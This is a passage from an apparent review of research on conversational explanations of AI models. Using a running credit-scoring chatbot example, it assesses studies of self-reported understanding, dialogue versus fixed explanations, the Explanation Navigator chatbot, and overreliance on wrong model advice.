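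An invented example shows what a weak relationship means for the bank. Suppose 100 customers read the chatbot's first explanation and 60 of them understand it. Of those 60, 90% (54 people) say they understand. Of the other 40, 75% (30 people) say the same. The chatbot stops explaining to all 84, but only 64% of them have understood. Among all 100 customers the figure was 60%, so a "yes" gives the chatbot almost no information about whether a customer has understood.

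Because most customers say yes whether or not they have understood, a "no" is more informative than a "yes". About 40% of all customers don't understand, but among the 16 who say they don't, the share is 63% (10 customers). Luo and colleagues' theorem requires both answers to be truthful, but a real chatbot has better reason to act on a "no" than to stop after a "yes".

In studies of tutoring sessions, Graesser, Person and colleagues found that students' answers to questions such as "do you understand?" were a poor guide to what they knew, and that stronger students were sometimes more likely to say no. A strong student may be better at noticing when she doesn't understand a step. Her "no" still identifies a real gap, but a tutor who took it as a sign of low ability would give her the wrong kind of help. SNAPE-PM partly avoids this mistake because it estimates a user's expertise separately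 from how well they understand each fact.

Human tutors don't read their students well enough to make up for poor self-reports. Chi, Siler and Jeong (2004) found that tutors could judge how much of the correct explanation a student understood, but were bad at recognising the student's misconceptions. A tutor might notice that the applicant was vague about utilisation but not discover that she thought the score rose in a straight line.

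### Better ways to ask

Self-reports have advantages. A click takes a second, while a test takes time and effort that a customer may resent, as Moore and Paris warned. Satisfaction also matters, because a customer who hates the chatbot will stop using it. Some self-reports are also more trustworthy than others.

The chatbot should ask users about specific concepts rather than their overall understanding. People judge their knowledge of facts better than their knowledge of mechanisms, so "do you know what utilisation means?" should get a more reliable answer than "do you understand how we scored you?". The chatbot can also use the answer to decide what to explain next. For these reasons, EDGE's questions about whether students knew a particular concept seem better than a general question at the end would have been.

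Wording can also change what people think they are judging. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues that people asked how something works may answer the easier question of how to use it. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to connect her phone, not learn about radio waves. People rate their understanding lower when the question is clearly about the mechanism. The applicant might say she understands the model because she knows she should reduce her debt. She would have more reason to hesitate if the chatbot asked whether she could describe how her score changes as her debt falls.

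The chatbot could also have the applicant explain first and rate her understanding afterwards. She would have to explain the mechanism, in this case how owing £4,000 lowered her score. Kling's *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* quotes a summary of experiments in which Fernbach and colleagues asked people to explain in detail how political policies work. Explaining weakened people's illusion of understanding and moderated their views, but listing reasons for their preferences did not. By analogy, asking the applicant why she thinks the decision was fair would probably do little to expose a gap in her understanding.

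The online half of Chromik and colleagues' experiment suggests that explaining helps less when people can get through it quickly. Someone also has to judge whether the explanation is right.

Asking a question with a definite answer avoids both problems. Suppose that 90% of the 60 customers who have understood answer correctly, and so do 30% of the other 40, through luck or partial knowledge. Then 54 of the 66 customers who answer correctly, or 82%, have understood, compared with 64% of those who merely said they understood. Chromik and colleagues' results suggest that the chatbot should then show the customer the right answer, because people stayed confident until they saw how they had done.

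The chatbot could ask the applicant to predict her score at 70% utilisation, then run the model and show her the result. This would also help her catch a false explanation, which none of the rating questions can do. If the chatbot had said that her short credit history lowered her score, she would expect a higher score with an average history. But her history had actually added 3 points, so the model would probably give her a lower score, and she would have good reason to doubt the explanation.

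## Controlled tests of dialogue and rephrasing against fixed explanations

When the bank's chatbot explained "utilisation" to the credit applicant, she learned a fact that the table had left out, spent another minute thinking about her score, and got an answer to her own question. She might have understood just as much without any dialogue if the bank had printed the definition under the table. To find out whether adapting an explanation helps, an experimenter has to assign people to groups at random, test what they understand, and give every group the same information and the same amount of time. Several research teams have done the first two, but controlling information and time has proved harder.

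### Choosing questions or reading the full report

Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people online to learn how a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One group got a written report containing every available explanation of each prediction. The other group got the same explanations one at a time by clicking on questions in a chat window. They could ask which attributes mattered most or least, how strongly each one counted, what would reverse the prediction, and which conditions were enough to keep it the same. They could also ask what would happen if a single attribute changed, and how that attribute's values were distributed in the data.

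The experiment had three phases:

- **Intuition.** Participants guessed the incomes of ten people without seeing the model's predictions or any explanations.
- **Learning.** For each of ten more people, participants made a guess, saw the model's prediction and studied the explanations. They then predicted the model's output for a slightly altered version of that person.
- **Final test.** Participants predicted the model's output for the ten people from the first phase, without any help.

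Unlike Chromik and colleagues' lending experiment, this study first measured how well people could guess without explanations. The two groups had similar scores on this intuition test, but the dialogue group did better on the final simulation test (p = 0.004).

Mindlin and colleagues don't give the size of this advantage, but it can be estimated from their test statistic. A randomly chosen dialogue user would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the dialogue made no difference. That is a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. The reported p-value fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.007, which is still strong evidence. These figures compare the groups at the end and don't show how much anyone learned. The change in a person's score between the first and last phases would mean little, because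 the first phase scored people against real incomes and the last scored them against the model's predictions.

The analysis also covers only 107 of the 200 participants. Mindlin and colleagues excluded people who rushed, didn't finish or failed attention checks. They also excluded anyone who justified an answer in the final test by "work-life balance", an attribute they had filled with random values. This last rule may have favoured the dialogue. Everyone who read the report saw that work-life balance was the least important attribute, but dialogue users learned this only if they asked. Those who asked few questions may therefore have been more likely to rely on the attribute and be excluded. The final groups were nearly equal, with 54 report readers and 53 dialogue users, so the rule probably didn't remove many more people from one group than the other.

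Dialogue users didn't rate their own understanding significantly higher than report readers did, and they weren't more confident in their final answers. As with SNAPE-PM, ratings alone would not have shown the benefit.

Mindlin and colleagues then compared the questions asked by the highest and lowest scorers in the dialogue group. High scorers typically asked first which attributes mattered most, and then what would happen if particular attributes changed. Low scorers asked fewer questions and more often began with the effect of a single attribute. Across the group, people who asked more about individual attributes tended to score higher (r = 0.51). This doesn't prove that asking those questions raised their scores, since keen participants may both ask more questions and learn more from any explanation. Both the highest and the lowest scorers rated the "what if this changed?" answers as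 the least useful. A designer who relied on those ratings might have removed the question that high scorers used most.

This experiment is good evidence for letting people choose what to read. It doesn't test the rest of the feedback loop, because the system had one fixed answer to each question and users couldn't say they hadn't understood it. Choosing may have helped mainly by sparing people the clutter of a full report. A short fixed report that began with the most important attributes and then showed what would happen if each one changed might have worked as well.

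The result may not carry over to the credit applicant's table either. In a pilot study, 80 computer science students tried to learn a model that predicts diabetes from medical measurements. They found the terms unfamiliar and the numerical thresholds hard to remember, so Mindlin and colleagues switched to income data, which consists mostly of categories such as occupation. The applicant's utilisation is more like the diabetes data, because it is a number whose effect is flat in some ranges and steep in the middle.

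### Asking anything or rereading

A list of questions can't cover everything a beginner might want to know. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) tested free conversation before they had a chatbot capable of it. They told participants they were talking to an AI system, but human experts typed the replies.

The 120 participants judged image classifiers from heat maps, which highlight the parts of a photo that most influenced a model's answer. Each test question showed a photo that three models had given the same label, such as "Siamese cat", and a heat map for each model. Participants picked the model they expected to be most accurate on new photos. In the cat example, the best choice was the model that relied on the cat's head and body and ignored the background. Participants first answered five questions. Half of them then discussed an example heat map with the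 expert, while the other half studied the same material alone for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation. Everyone then took the test again.

The experiment made heat maps with two methods, LIME and Grad-CAM. With LIME, accuracy rose from 38% to 53% among people who had a conversation, and from 37% to 40% among those who reread. With Grad-CAM, it rose from 82% to 92% after a conversation and fell from 81% to 79% after rereading.

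The first test also showed that people's ratings of their own understanding tracked their performance poorly. Before any conversation, participants with Grad-CAM were right more than twice as often as those with LIME, but both groups rated their understanding about the same, a little above 4 out of 7. Grad-CAM's heat maps probably looked sensible enough to guide a choice even when people had no idea how the method worked.

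In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the expert with a chatbot. They had LLaVA-1.5, a language model that can also take images as input, write practice conversations about heat maps. A filter removed replies that it classified as false, and the researchers trained the model on the rest. Five rounds of this produced a new version, EMCEE. The researchers then randomly assigned 60 people without AI expertise to talk to LLaVA-1.5, talk to EMCEE or reread the explanation for 15 minutes. The table averages their results over four methods of making heat maps. Acceptance combines ratings of how useful the explanations were, how easy they were to use and whether the person would want them in future.

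| Before → after | Rereading | LLaVA-1.5 | EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice of model | 45% → 47% | 46% → 54% | 46% → 67% |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 4.15 → 4.10 | 3.90 → 4.70 | 3.90 → 5.20 |
| Acceptance (1–7) | 4.78 → 4.58 | 4.85 → 5.23 | 4.82 → 5.69 |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.05 → 4.08 | 4.14 → 4.44 | 4.10 → 4.98 |

After the conversation, EMCEE's users answered about one more of the test's five questions correctly than before it. That is a large gain for 15 minutes, and the difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.007). But only five people used each combination of chatbot and heat map method, so the experiment can't show which methods benefit most from conversation.

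LLaVA-1.5 users' scores rose by less than half a question, but their self-rated understanding rose by 0.8 points. Some of what they believed they had learned was probably false. Three annotators checked 30 answers from each chatbot and rated 72% of LLaVA-1.5's and 83% of EMCEE's as factually correct. The filter removed one reply from the training conversations for claiming that Grad-CAM has no limitations, but it was right only about 80% of the time on held-out examples, so similar claims may have remained. A user who believed one would trust Grad-CAM's heat maps too much.

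Conversation and rereading took about the same time in both experiments, so extra time doesn't explain the difference. Extra information might, because the people who reread got nothing new, while those in a conversation could ask for any fact they were missing. About a quarter of the 358 questions people asked the two chatbots were general, such as "What is a deep learning model?", and a printed glossary could have answered many of these.

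### A chatbot or a page of answers

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with a fixed page of explanations. They asked 42 people in decision-making jobs to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time of day and the season. Everyone could see a model's predictions and charts of how each factor had contributed. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind.

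One group could question a chatbot that had access to the model. The other had a fixed page of questions and answers on the topics the chatbot was designed to cover, based partly on what people had asked in a pilot. After 16 practice cases with feedback, participants made predictions for new cases, then answered eight questions about how the model behaved and eight about where it went wrong. They did all of this without the chatbot or page, whereas participants in the TalkToModel study could look things up.

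Kruschel and colleagues found no difference between the groups on any of the three measures. Participants overall were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. They correctly answered 48% of the questions about the model's behaviour, where guessing would give 20%, and 33% of the questions about its errors, where guessing would give 17%. These results do not show that the charts or the help were responsible for participants' performance, because everyone had both, as well as feedback and some common sense about how wind affects cycling.

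These are preliminary results from a trial run for a larger study. If the 42 participants were split evenly between the two groups, the trial had less than a 50% chance of detecting an advantage for the chatbot as large as the dialogue's in Mindlin and colleagues' experiment. Participants also made only modest use of the help, which limited how much the chatbot could benefit them. Kruschel and colleagues plan to encourage more use in the full study.

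### Telling a language model to adapt

Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, gave every participant a chatbot and varied its instructions. Participants had up to 15 minutes to learn about the board game Quarto, the formation of black holes or the stages of sleep from Llama 3.1, an openly available language model released in 2024. For some participants, the researchers instructed the model only to act as an explainer. For the rest, they also instructed it to keep finding out what the user didn't understand and adjust its help accordingly, which they call building an explanation together with the user.

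The results cover 277 people. The longer instructions made no significant difference to their test scores.

| | Plain instructions | Instructions to check and adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the topic | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Correct answers on applying it | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Self-rated understanding before → after (1–5) | 2.4 → 3.7 | 2.5 → 3.8 |
| Rating of how far the chatbot built the explanation with the user (1–5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |

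Users noticed that the second chatbot behaved differently. It asked more checking questions, tested what they already knew more often, and got them to explain things themselves. They sent it 9.3 messages on average instead of 8.2 and talked to it for about a minute longer, but the tests detected no additional learning.

Fichtel and colleagues tested understanding only after the conversation, because a test beforehand might have taught people something. So the study can't show how much either group learned, or whether their self-ratings rose more than their understanding did. It also had no group that read a fixed text, so it can't show whether 15 minutes with either chatbot works better than 15 minutes with an encyclopedia.

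The result may have occurred because the chatbot adapted poorly. Fichtel and colleagues looked for moments when a user of the second chatbot signalled that they hadn't understood, and checked whether the next explanations were easier to read. Their measure, the Gunning Fog index, estimates reading difficulty from sentence and word length. Difficulty fell by about 15% for sleep and 14% for black holes but rose by 38% for Quarto. This is a crude measure of adaptation, since a player who can't follow a rule may need a worked example, which can take longer sentences than the rule. The result also comes from only 14 dialogues.

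Software labelled only about one in ten dialogues with the second chatbot as containing a signal of non-understanding, yet people later got roughly a quarter of the questions about their topic wrong. Most of those mistakes must have gone unmentioned in the conversation, which is a problem for a system that changes its explanation only when users say they don't understand.

Fichtel and colleagues suggest that the longer instructions helped some people and hindered others, because that group had more very high and very low scores. The evidence is thin, since the two groups' scores had similar standard deviations, 16.6 and 15.6 percentage points. Users of the second chatbot scored slightly higher when they or the chatbot explained more, but both correlations are weak. The researchers also read nine dialogues closely and found that with the plain instructions the chatbot often delivered long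 monologues that left users little to do.

### Changing only the words

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that Google researchers ran without dialogue. A Gemini language model simplified 31 passages from medical papers, contracts, literature and other sources. Other Gemini models scored trial rewrites for readability and faithfulness to the original, and revised the rewriting instructions across 824 rounds.

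The researchers then randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original passages, simplified ones or both, and to answer questions with five options each. Nobody read passages from a field they had studied. Only some participants could look back at the text.

Readers of the simplified text got 48.2% of the questions right, compared with 44.3% for readers of the original, a gain of 3.9 percentage points. For medical papers, the gain was much larger, at 14.6 points. The gain was about the same whether or not people could look back at the text, so simplifying it didn't just make the answers easier to find.

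Confidence rose in more subjects than accuracy did. Readers of simplified biology and literature passages were significantly more confident in their answers, but Guidroz and colleagues do not list either subject among those where accuracy clearly improved. They conclude that increased confidence is a poor substitute for a comprehension test.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of rewording, because the simplified passages add information. One original passage uses the phrase "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma". The simplified version explains that emphysema is "a disease that damages the air sacs in the lungs", and defines other terms too. These definitions may account for much of the improvement on medical papers, which are full of such terms.

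That passage produced the largest improvement on any single question, 38 percentage points. But its simplified version mistakenly says the disease is "becoming more common". The original says "increasingly recognized", which may only mean that doctors have become better at spotting it. The question was only about what happens to patients' lungs, so the answers couldn't show whether readers had picked up the mistake. The automated checks for faithfulness evidently didn't prevent it.

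Gemini simplified each passage once for all readers, but a chatbot that rewords an explanation for one person has to match that person's level. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) found in *ELI-Why* that GPT-4 often failed to do this. They asked it to answer "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, for readers with an elementary, high school or graduate education. People who didn't know the intended level then judged which readers each answer would suit. Across 400 questions, their judgments matched the intended level only about half the time, compared with the third expected from guessing. They thought most of the answers were for high school readers.

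GPT-4's answers for graduates were almost twice as long as those for elementary readers and used more uncommon words. But on a standard readability formula, the scores for all three levels mostly fell between high school and college. For comparison, the researchers searched the web for passages written for each level, and people matched these to the right level 79% of the time. This comparison slightly favors the web passages, because the researchers could look for elementary explanations on a forum for simple explanations and for graduate ones in journals. They did this for only 40 questions.

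In a second study, people with different educational backgrounds said whether an explanation introduced a concept that was new to them and whether they could connect it to something they already knew. On average, they found the web passages about 20% more informative than GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 did worst with physics graduates, giving them an informative explanation at their own level for only 19% of the questions.

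Neither study tested comprehension. The GPT-4 version also dates from 2023, and newer models may match a requested level more closely. Still, the result gives one reason a feedback loop might need several rounds. If the applicant asked for a simpler explanation and got a shorter one at the same reading level, she would have to ask again.

### Separating adaptation from time and content

When one group in these experiments does better than another, up to four differences could be responsible. People in the better group may have chosen what to read, spent longer on it, received more information, or had an explainer that adapted to them, meaning that it changed what came next in response to their reactions. The table shows which of these could have differed between the groups in each experiment.

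| Comparison | Choice | Time | Information | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindlin and colleagues: list of questions or full report | Yes | Possibly | No more than in the report | No |
| Zhang and colleagues: human expert or rereading | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues: chatbot or rereading | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kruschel and colleagues: chatbot or page of answers | Slightly | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
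| Fichtel and colleagues: chatbot told to adapt or not | No | About a minute | Possibly | Yes |
| Guidroz and colleagues: simplified or original text | No | Possibly | Yes, definitions | No |

In every experiment in the table that found a clear benefit, the conditions could also have differed in the choice or information they gave users. Fichtel and colleagues came closest to varying adaptation alone, and found no benefit. Their result is evidence against telling Llama 3.1 to adapt, but much weaker evidence against adaptation itself, because the chatbot adapted so unevenly. SNAPE-PM adapts more systematically and did better than a fixed explanation, but it used almost twice as many turns.

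Some recent experiments control one factor more tightly. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026) describes a study of 240 people who read about cause and effect either in direct statements or as a story. The facts, diagrams and questions are the same in both versions, so the study isolates the effect of wording. Guidroz and colleagues could not do this because they added definitions. *Bridging the Dual Nature* instead varies the content of 106 live conversations about Quarto, which participants found similarly natural whatever the explainers talked about. In a trial with 316 people, Xuan and colleagues separate the effect of warning users about what an explanation leaves out from the effect of supplying the missing information.

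To measure adaptation itself, the bank could randomly assign its customers to five groups and ask each customer to predict the model's output for one new case. Suppose the share who answered correctly in each group was:

- **Table only:** 40%
- **Table and a page of common questions and answers:** 52%
- **Table and the transcript of another customer's dialogue with the full chatbot:** 54%
- **Table and a chatbot that answers questions but repeats itself when a customer says "I don't understand":** 57%
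- **Table and the full chatbot, which revises its explanation instead:** 60%

The page of answers raises the score by 12 points, so most of the chatbot's 20-point advantage over the table could come from information that the bank could print. Customers who read a transcript see the same words as the person who had the dialogue, and take about as long if the bank shows it at the original pace, but the questions and revisions were meant for someone else. The 6-point difference between the transcript and the full chatbot is therefore the value of customers having their own dialogue. Only the last 3 points come from revising an explanation that has failed.

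None of the experiments in the table included a group that read someone else's dialogue, or a chatbot that repeated itself on purpose. One reason may be that the experiments were too small for such comparisons. The bank would need more than 4,000 people in each of the two chatbot groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference with one question per customer. Asking each customer several questions would reduce that number, but a study with 20 people per group could detect the effect of revision only if the effect were many times larger than 3 points.

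## An experiment on misunderstandings that users do not report

In Fichtel and colleagues' experiment, people rarely told the chatbot that they hadn't understood, but they later got about a quarter of the questions wrong. Some may not have known they had anything to report. In *Explanation Navigator*, published in September 2026, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi study one way this happens, in which a person reads an explanation correctly but then uses it to answer a question it can't settle.

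### Answers that the charts did not contain

The researchers first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. Each looked at the case of Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit but scored 31 when he needed 50. They saw a feature importance chart, a counterfactual explanation and a set of ICE curves, one at a time. After two minutes with each, they answered four questions using only that explanation and said how they reached their answers.

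In the table, "yes" means that the explanation answers the question. A number is how many of the nine people relied on an assumption of their own to answer it.

| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three inputs affected Alex's score most? | Yes | No (7) | No (9) |
| Did this input's current value raise or lower his score? | Yes | No (4) | No (6) |
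| If this input increased, would his score rise or fall? | No (4) | No (1) | Yes |
| What could he change to score 50? | No (3) | Yes | Yes |

Participants generally answered correctly when the explanation contained the answer, but they rarely noticed when it didn't. One thought Alex's on-time payment rate had affected his score most because its curve was steepest, and all nine ranked the inputs by the slope or shape of their curves. But a curve's slope shows only how changing the input would affect the score, not how much the input has already affected it. The credit applicant's utilisation curve is flat around her 80%. If she judged by the slope there, she would conclude that utilisation hardly mattered, when it had lowered her score by 14 points, more than any other input.

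The opposite mistake is to infer from a feature importance chart what a change would do. Suppose two banks compare every applicant with someone who has four loans. The first takes off 9 points for one loan, 6 for two and 3 for three. The second takes off 3 for one, 6 for two and 9 for three. An applicant with two loans sees −6 on her chart at either bank, but a third loan would raise her score by 3 points at the first bank and lower it by 3 at the second.

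Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers SHAP, the method behind Alex's chart, and any other method whose contributions add up to the gap between one person's score and the average, and which treats each input separately whenever the model does. If the model can take complicated enough shapes, as most neural networks can, no rule for reading the contributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether raising an input would raise the output. The problem doesn't arise with linear models. For other models, they recommend running the model many times with changed inputs, which is what an ICE curve does.

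Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi call an explanation "leaky" when people can read it correctly only if they know details it hides. They borrow the word from programmers, who use it for simplifications that fail in the same way. An explanation can be leaky for one question and adequate for another.

The interviews may have encouraged some of the guessing. Asking someone which three inputs mattered most implies that the chart contains the answer, and it is awkward to admit to an interviewer that you can't find it.

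Next, the researchers put all three explanations on one screen, so that every question could be answered from at least one of them. People often relied on the explanation they found most intuitive and used the others to support it. One participant ranked the inputs from the ICE curves, saw what seemed to be the same ranking in the feature importance chart, and took this as proof that the curves could be used to rank inputs. Another couldn't understand the increases and decreases on the feature importance chart and used the curves for everything.

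Finally, participants each chose one explanation and asked a chatbot about it. Like TalkToModel, the chatbot answered questions by running a suitable tool. This made the right information easier to get but often didn't correct misreadings. One participant read a feature importance chart and still believed that the inputs changed in a counterfactual must be the important ones. The chatbot had supplied the right chart but hadn't mentioned that the counterfactual couldn't rank inputs by importance.

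Everyone went through these stages in the same order, so they had already committed to an interpretation twice before they used the chatbot. People who used the chatbot first might have been easier to correct.

### Easy to read and easy to misread

Nine interviews can show how people misunderstand explanations, but they are too few to measure how often. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) had already tested 200 people in the UK on explanations of models that predict the risk of a chronic disease. They used models simple enough for every explanation to be exact, so unfaithful explanations couldn't have caused any misreading. For each of four types of explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them.

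"Cannot infer" was therefore the right answer four times out of eight, but people chose it only 1.9 times on average. The table shows how well they did on the statements that the explanations gave enough information to judge.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Map of how the prediction changes as two inputs vary | 85% |
| Importance of each input across all predictions | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
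| The model itself, as an equation or a decision tree | 50% |

Participants also rated the first two as the easiest to understand. The limits they recognised most often were those of counterfactuals, but only 39% of participants recognised them.

The experiment only partly supports Xuan and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations people understand best are also the ones they misread most. Counterfactuals fit the pattern, since people found them hard to understand and misread them less. But people understood the model itself least of all, and the analysis found no significant difference between how often they misread it and how often they misread the two easy explanations. The statements also differed between explanations, and some may have been harder than others.

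The results on confidence matter more for a feedback loop. When an explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, people who judged it correctly were more confident than those who got it wrong. When it did not, people who recognised this tended to be less confident than those who gave an answer anyway. That difference was significant for feature importance and for the model itself, but not for the other two explanations. As with the illusion of explanatory depth, people were overconfident, here about things the explanation had not shown them.

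People who did well on the first kind of statement were not significantly better at the second. A comprehension test covering only what a chart shows would therefore have missed most of these misreadings.

In the 2023 study, Xuan and colleagues also considered remedies. They doubted that telling people an explanation's limits would be enough, partly because no one can list everything it leaves out. They suggested pairing explanations so that each fills the other's gaps. The later interviews showed that pairing wasn't enough either, because people with both charts in front of them still read one as if it were the other.

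### The Explanation Navigator

The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that combines the two remedies and applies them only when the user asks about something her current explanation doesn't cover. Suppose the credit applicant is looking at her table and asks whether her score would go up if she used less of her credit. The chatbot then takes four steps:

1. It works out what she wants to know, which is the effect of changing an input.
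2. It checks whether the table can show her that, using a stored description of what the table is for, how the program makes it and what nobody can conclude from it.
3. It tells her that the table can't answer her question, because it compares her current details with an average applicant's and doesn't test any changes.
4. It shows her the ICE curve for utilisation and explains why this does answer her question.

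If the table had contained the answer, the chatbot would have skipped the last two steps and answered from the table. The language model GPT-5.1 interprets the questions and words the replies, while ordinary programs calculate the charts. The researchers wrote the stored descriptions themselves and included the misreadings they had seen in the interviews. They checked 100 questions from the trial described below and found that the language model had picked a suitable tool for 83.

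The idea of explaining why an inference fails before offering a better one comes from education research. A refutation text states a common misconception, explains why it is wrong and gives the correct account. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that refutation texts consistently did better than ordinary texts in controlled experiments.

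### Testing people without the chatbot

In the online trial, half of the 316 participants worked with feature importance charts and half with ICE curves. The researchers randomly divided each half into three groups of 51 to 54 people. The first group had only the chart and a short note about what it shows. The second could question a version of the chatbot that explained the chart's limits but never showed a different explanation. The third had the full Navigator. The chatbot groups practised on two sample applicants and had to ask at least five questions about each.

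The researchers then took the chatbot away and showed everyone the same type of chart for two new applicants, with five questions about each. Participants could answer four of the ten questions from the charts. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation", which was an option on every question.

| Correct answers | Chart only | Chatbot that explains limits | Full Navigator |
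|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, all ten questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Feature importance, four answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Feature importance, six unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, all ten questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| ICE curves, six unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The full Navigator also raised accuracy on the answerable ICE questions, by 13.4 percentage points over the chart alone. The improvements on unanswerable questions were large and statistically significant, both from the chart alone to the limited chatbot and from the limited chatbot to the full Navigator. But people who had used the full Navigator still gave an answer to more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

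Some of the published figures are inconsistent. For feature importance, four questions at 67.6% and six at 28.7% average 44.3%, not the reported 49.3%. The full Navigator's results average 71.6%, not the reported 76.0%. The improvement is about 27 points either way, so the error, wherever it is, makes little difference to the main finding.

### Habit, time and a missing group

Someone who answered "cannot tell" to every question would have scored 60%, higher than either group that had only a chart. The chatbots spent much of their time telling people what a chart couldn't show, so they may have taught people to answer "cannot tell" more often without understanding why.

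A habit of answering "cannot tell" can't explain the full Navigator's results. For habit alone to raise recognition from 28.7% to 65.7%, people would have had to switch to "cannot tell" on about half of the questions they would otherwise have answered. That would also have cut their accuracy on the answerable feature importance questions from 67.6% to about a third, but their accuracy rose to 80.4%.

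The limited chatbot's results with ICE curves are less clear. Judging from the overall scores, its users got about 72% of the answerable questions right, compared with 76% for people who had only the curves. A habit would produce a slight fall like this. But by the same calculation, users of the full Navigator got 89% right, and the researchers report no significant difference between the two chatbots on these questions. That 17-point gap should have been significant if the 13-point gap between the full Navigator and the curves alone was, so one of these figures is probably wrong too.

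People may also have learned which types of question a chart can answer without learning why. The test used the same types of question as the interviews, and the Navigator's stored descriptions included warnings about the mistakes people had made in the interviews. The chatbot groups had instructions to find out what the chart could and couldn't show, with sample questions, some close to those in the test. A user could have memorised that feature importance charts rank inputs but don't show the effect of changes. That is useful to know, but a new type of question would better test whether the user understood how the chart works.

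The test measured participants' understanding of a chart, not of the model. The right answer to an unanswerable question was always "cannot tell", even if a participant's guess about the model was correct. For example, if the credit applicant inferred from her counterfactual that utilisation had affected her score most, she would be right about the model, but only by luck.

Extra time may also explain some of the gain. The groups with only a chart took 10.1 minutes on average to complete the study, compared with 15.7 for the limited chatbot and 16.2 for the full Navigator. Extra practice could have helped both chatbot groups, but their times differed by only half a minute. Practice therefore can't easily explain why the full Navigator beat the limited version by 16 points for feature importance and 26 for ICE curves. This comparison is good evidence that showing people a second explanation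 helps once they know why the first one falls short.

The trial provides no evidence that people need to be told why the first explanation falls short. Testing this would have required a group whose chatbot simply answered each question with the right explanation, as most conversational explainers do. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi left this group out because ordinary conversation had failed to correct people in the interviews. But the nine people interviewed had already settled on their interpretations, and they did not take the trial's test. An ordinary conversational explainer might have produced much of the same gain.

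Participants took the test straight after the practice phase, and corrections of this kind can fade. In *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students* (Ferrero, Konstantinidis and Vadillo, 2020), 64 student teachers read texts refuting false beliefs about education. They held these beliefs less strongly immediately afterwards, but 30 days later the beliefs had returned to roughly their original strength, although they were still weaker than false beliefs the students hadn't read about. The texts also had no clear effect on whether the students intended to use teaching methods based on those beliefs. A bank customer may not need to remember her explanation for a month, but she might well wait until her next pay day to decide how much debt to repay.

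### When the user has no complaint

After using either chatbot, participants were much better at recognising what the charts left out, but they didn't rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand. People who used the limited chatbot rated the feature importance chart as less detailed than people who had only the chart did. They had seen the same kind of chart but understood it better, including how much it left out. If a bank had chosen between the two designs by asking customers whether the explanation had enough detail, it would have removed the warnings.

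The ratings were still of some use, since participants found the full Navigator more helpful than the limited chatbot and the test results also favored it. Adding a second explanation brought the ratings for detail back up, so a system can disclose an explanation's limits without leaving people dissatisfied.

More basically, a stopping rule based on satisfaction can miss this kind of misunderstanding, because someone who thinks she has her answer has no reason to type "I don't understand". People who had only ICE curves answered 84% of the questions that the curves couldn't settle. Asking users how sure they are may not help, since in the 2023 study the people who misread an explanation were often more confident than those who saw its limits.

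The Navigator is a partial solution because it looks for a misreading only when the user asks a question. Participants asked 11 or 12 questions on average, barely more than the required ten. The researchers used a language model to classify these questions, and it classified 78% as going beyond what the displayed chart could show. The questions gave the chatbot many chances to correct people, which it would not get with a customer who asks nothing.

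The credit applicant's mistake about 70% utilisation is one such misreading. If she had asked what she would score at 70%, the Navigator could have told her that her counterfactual doesn't show this and given her the ICE curve. She didn't ask because she believed she could work it out. Asking her to predict that score would still catch the mistake, and the chatbot should accept "I can't tell from this explanation" as an answer.

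## Tests of whether dialogue makes people follow wrong advice

The bank officer handling the credit applicant's case also reads the model's explanations, but he has to decide whether to approve her. He might understand every chart and still refuse a customer who would have repaid, because the model was wrong about her and its reasons sounded good. Testing whether he can read the charts would not reveal this, so an experimenter has to give him some wrong advice and see whether he takes it.

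### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

In the usual design, a participant decides a case alone, sees the advice and any explanation, and decides again. Researchers can tell whether the advice influenced her only if her first answer differed from it. They measure how often participants switch when their first answer was wrong and the advice is right (relative positive AI reliance), and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong (relative positive self-reliance). A low self-reliance score is a sign of overreliance.

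Suppose the officer reviews 100 applications and the model is right about 70 of them. Working alone, he gets 60 right. He and the model agree on 50 cases, and they are right on 40 of those and wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 50, where the model is right on 30 and he is right on 20.

| | Advice only | Advice and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the model's right answer (30 cases) | 12 | 24 |
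| Keeps his own right answer (20 cases) | 14 | 8 |
| Final decisions that are right (100 cases) | 66 | 72 |
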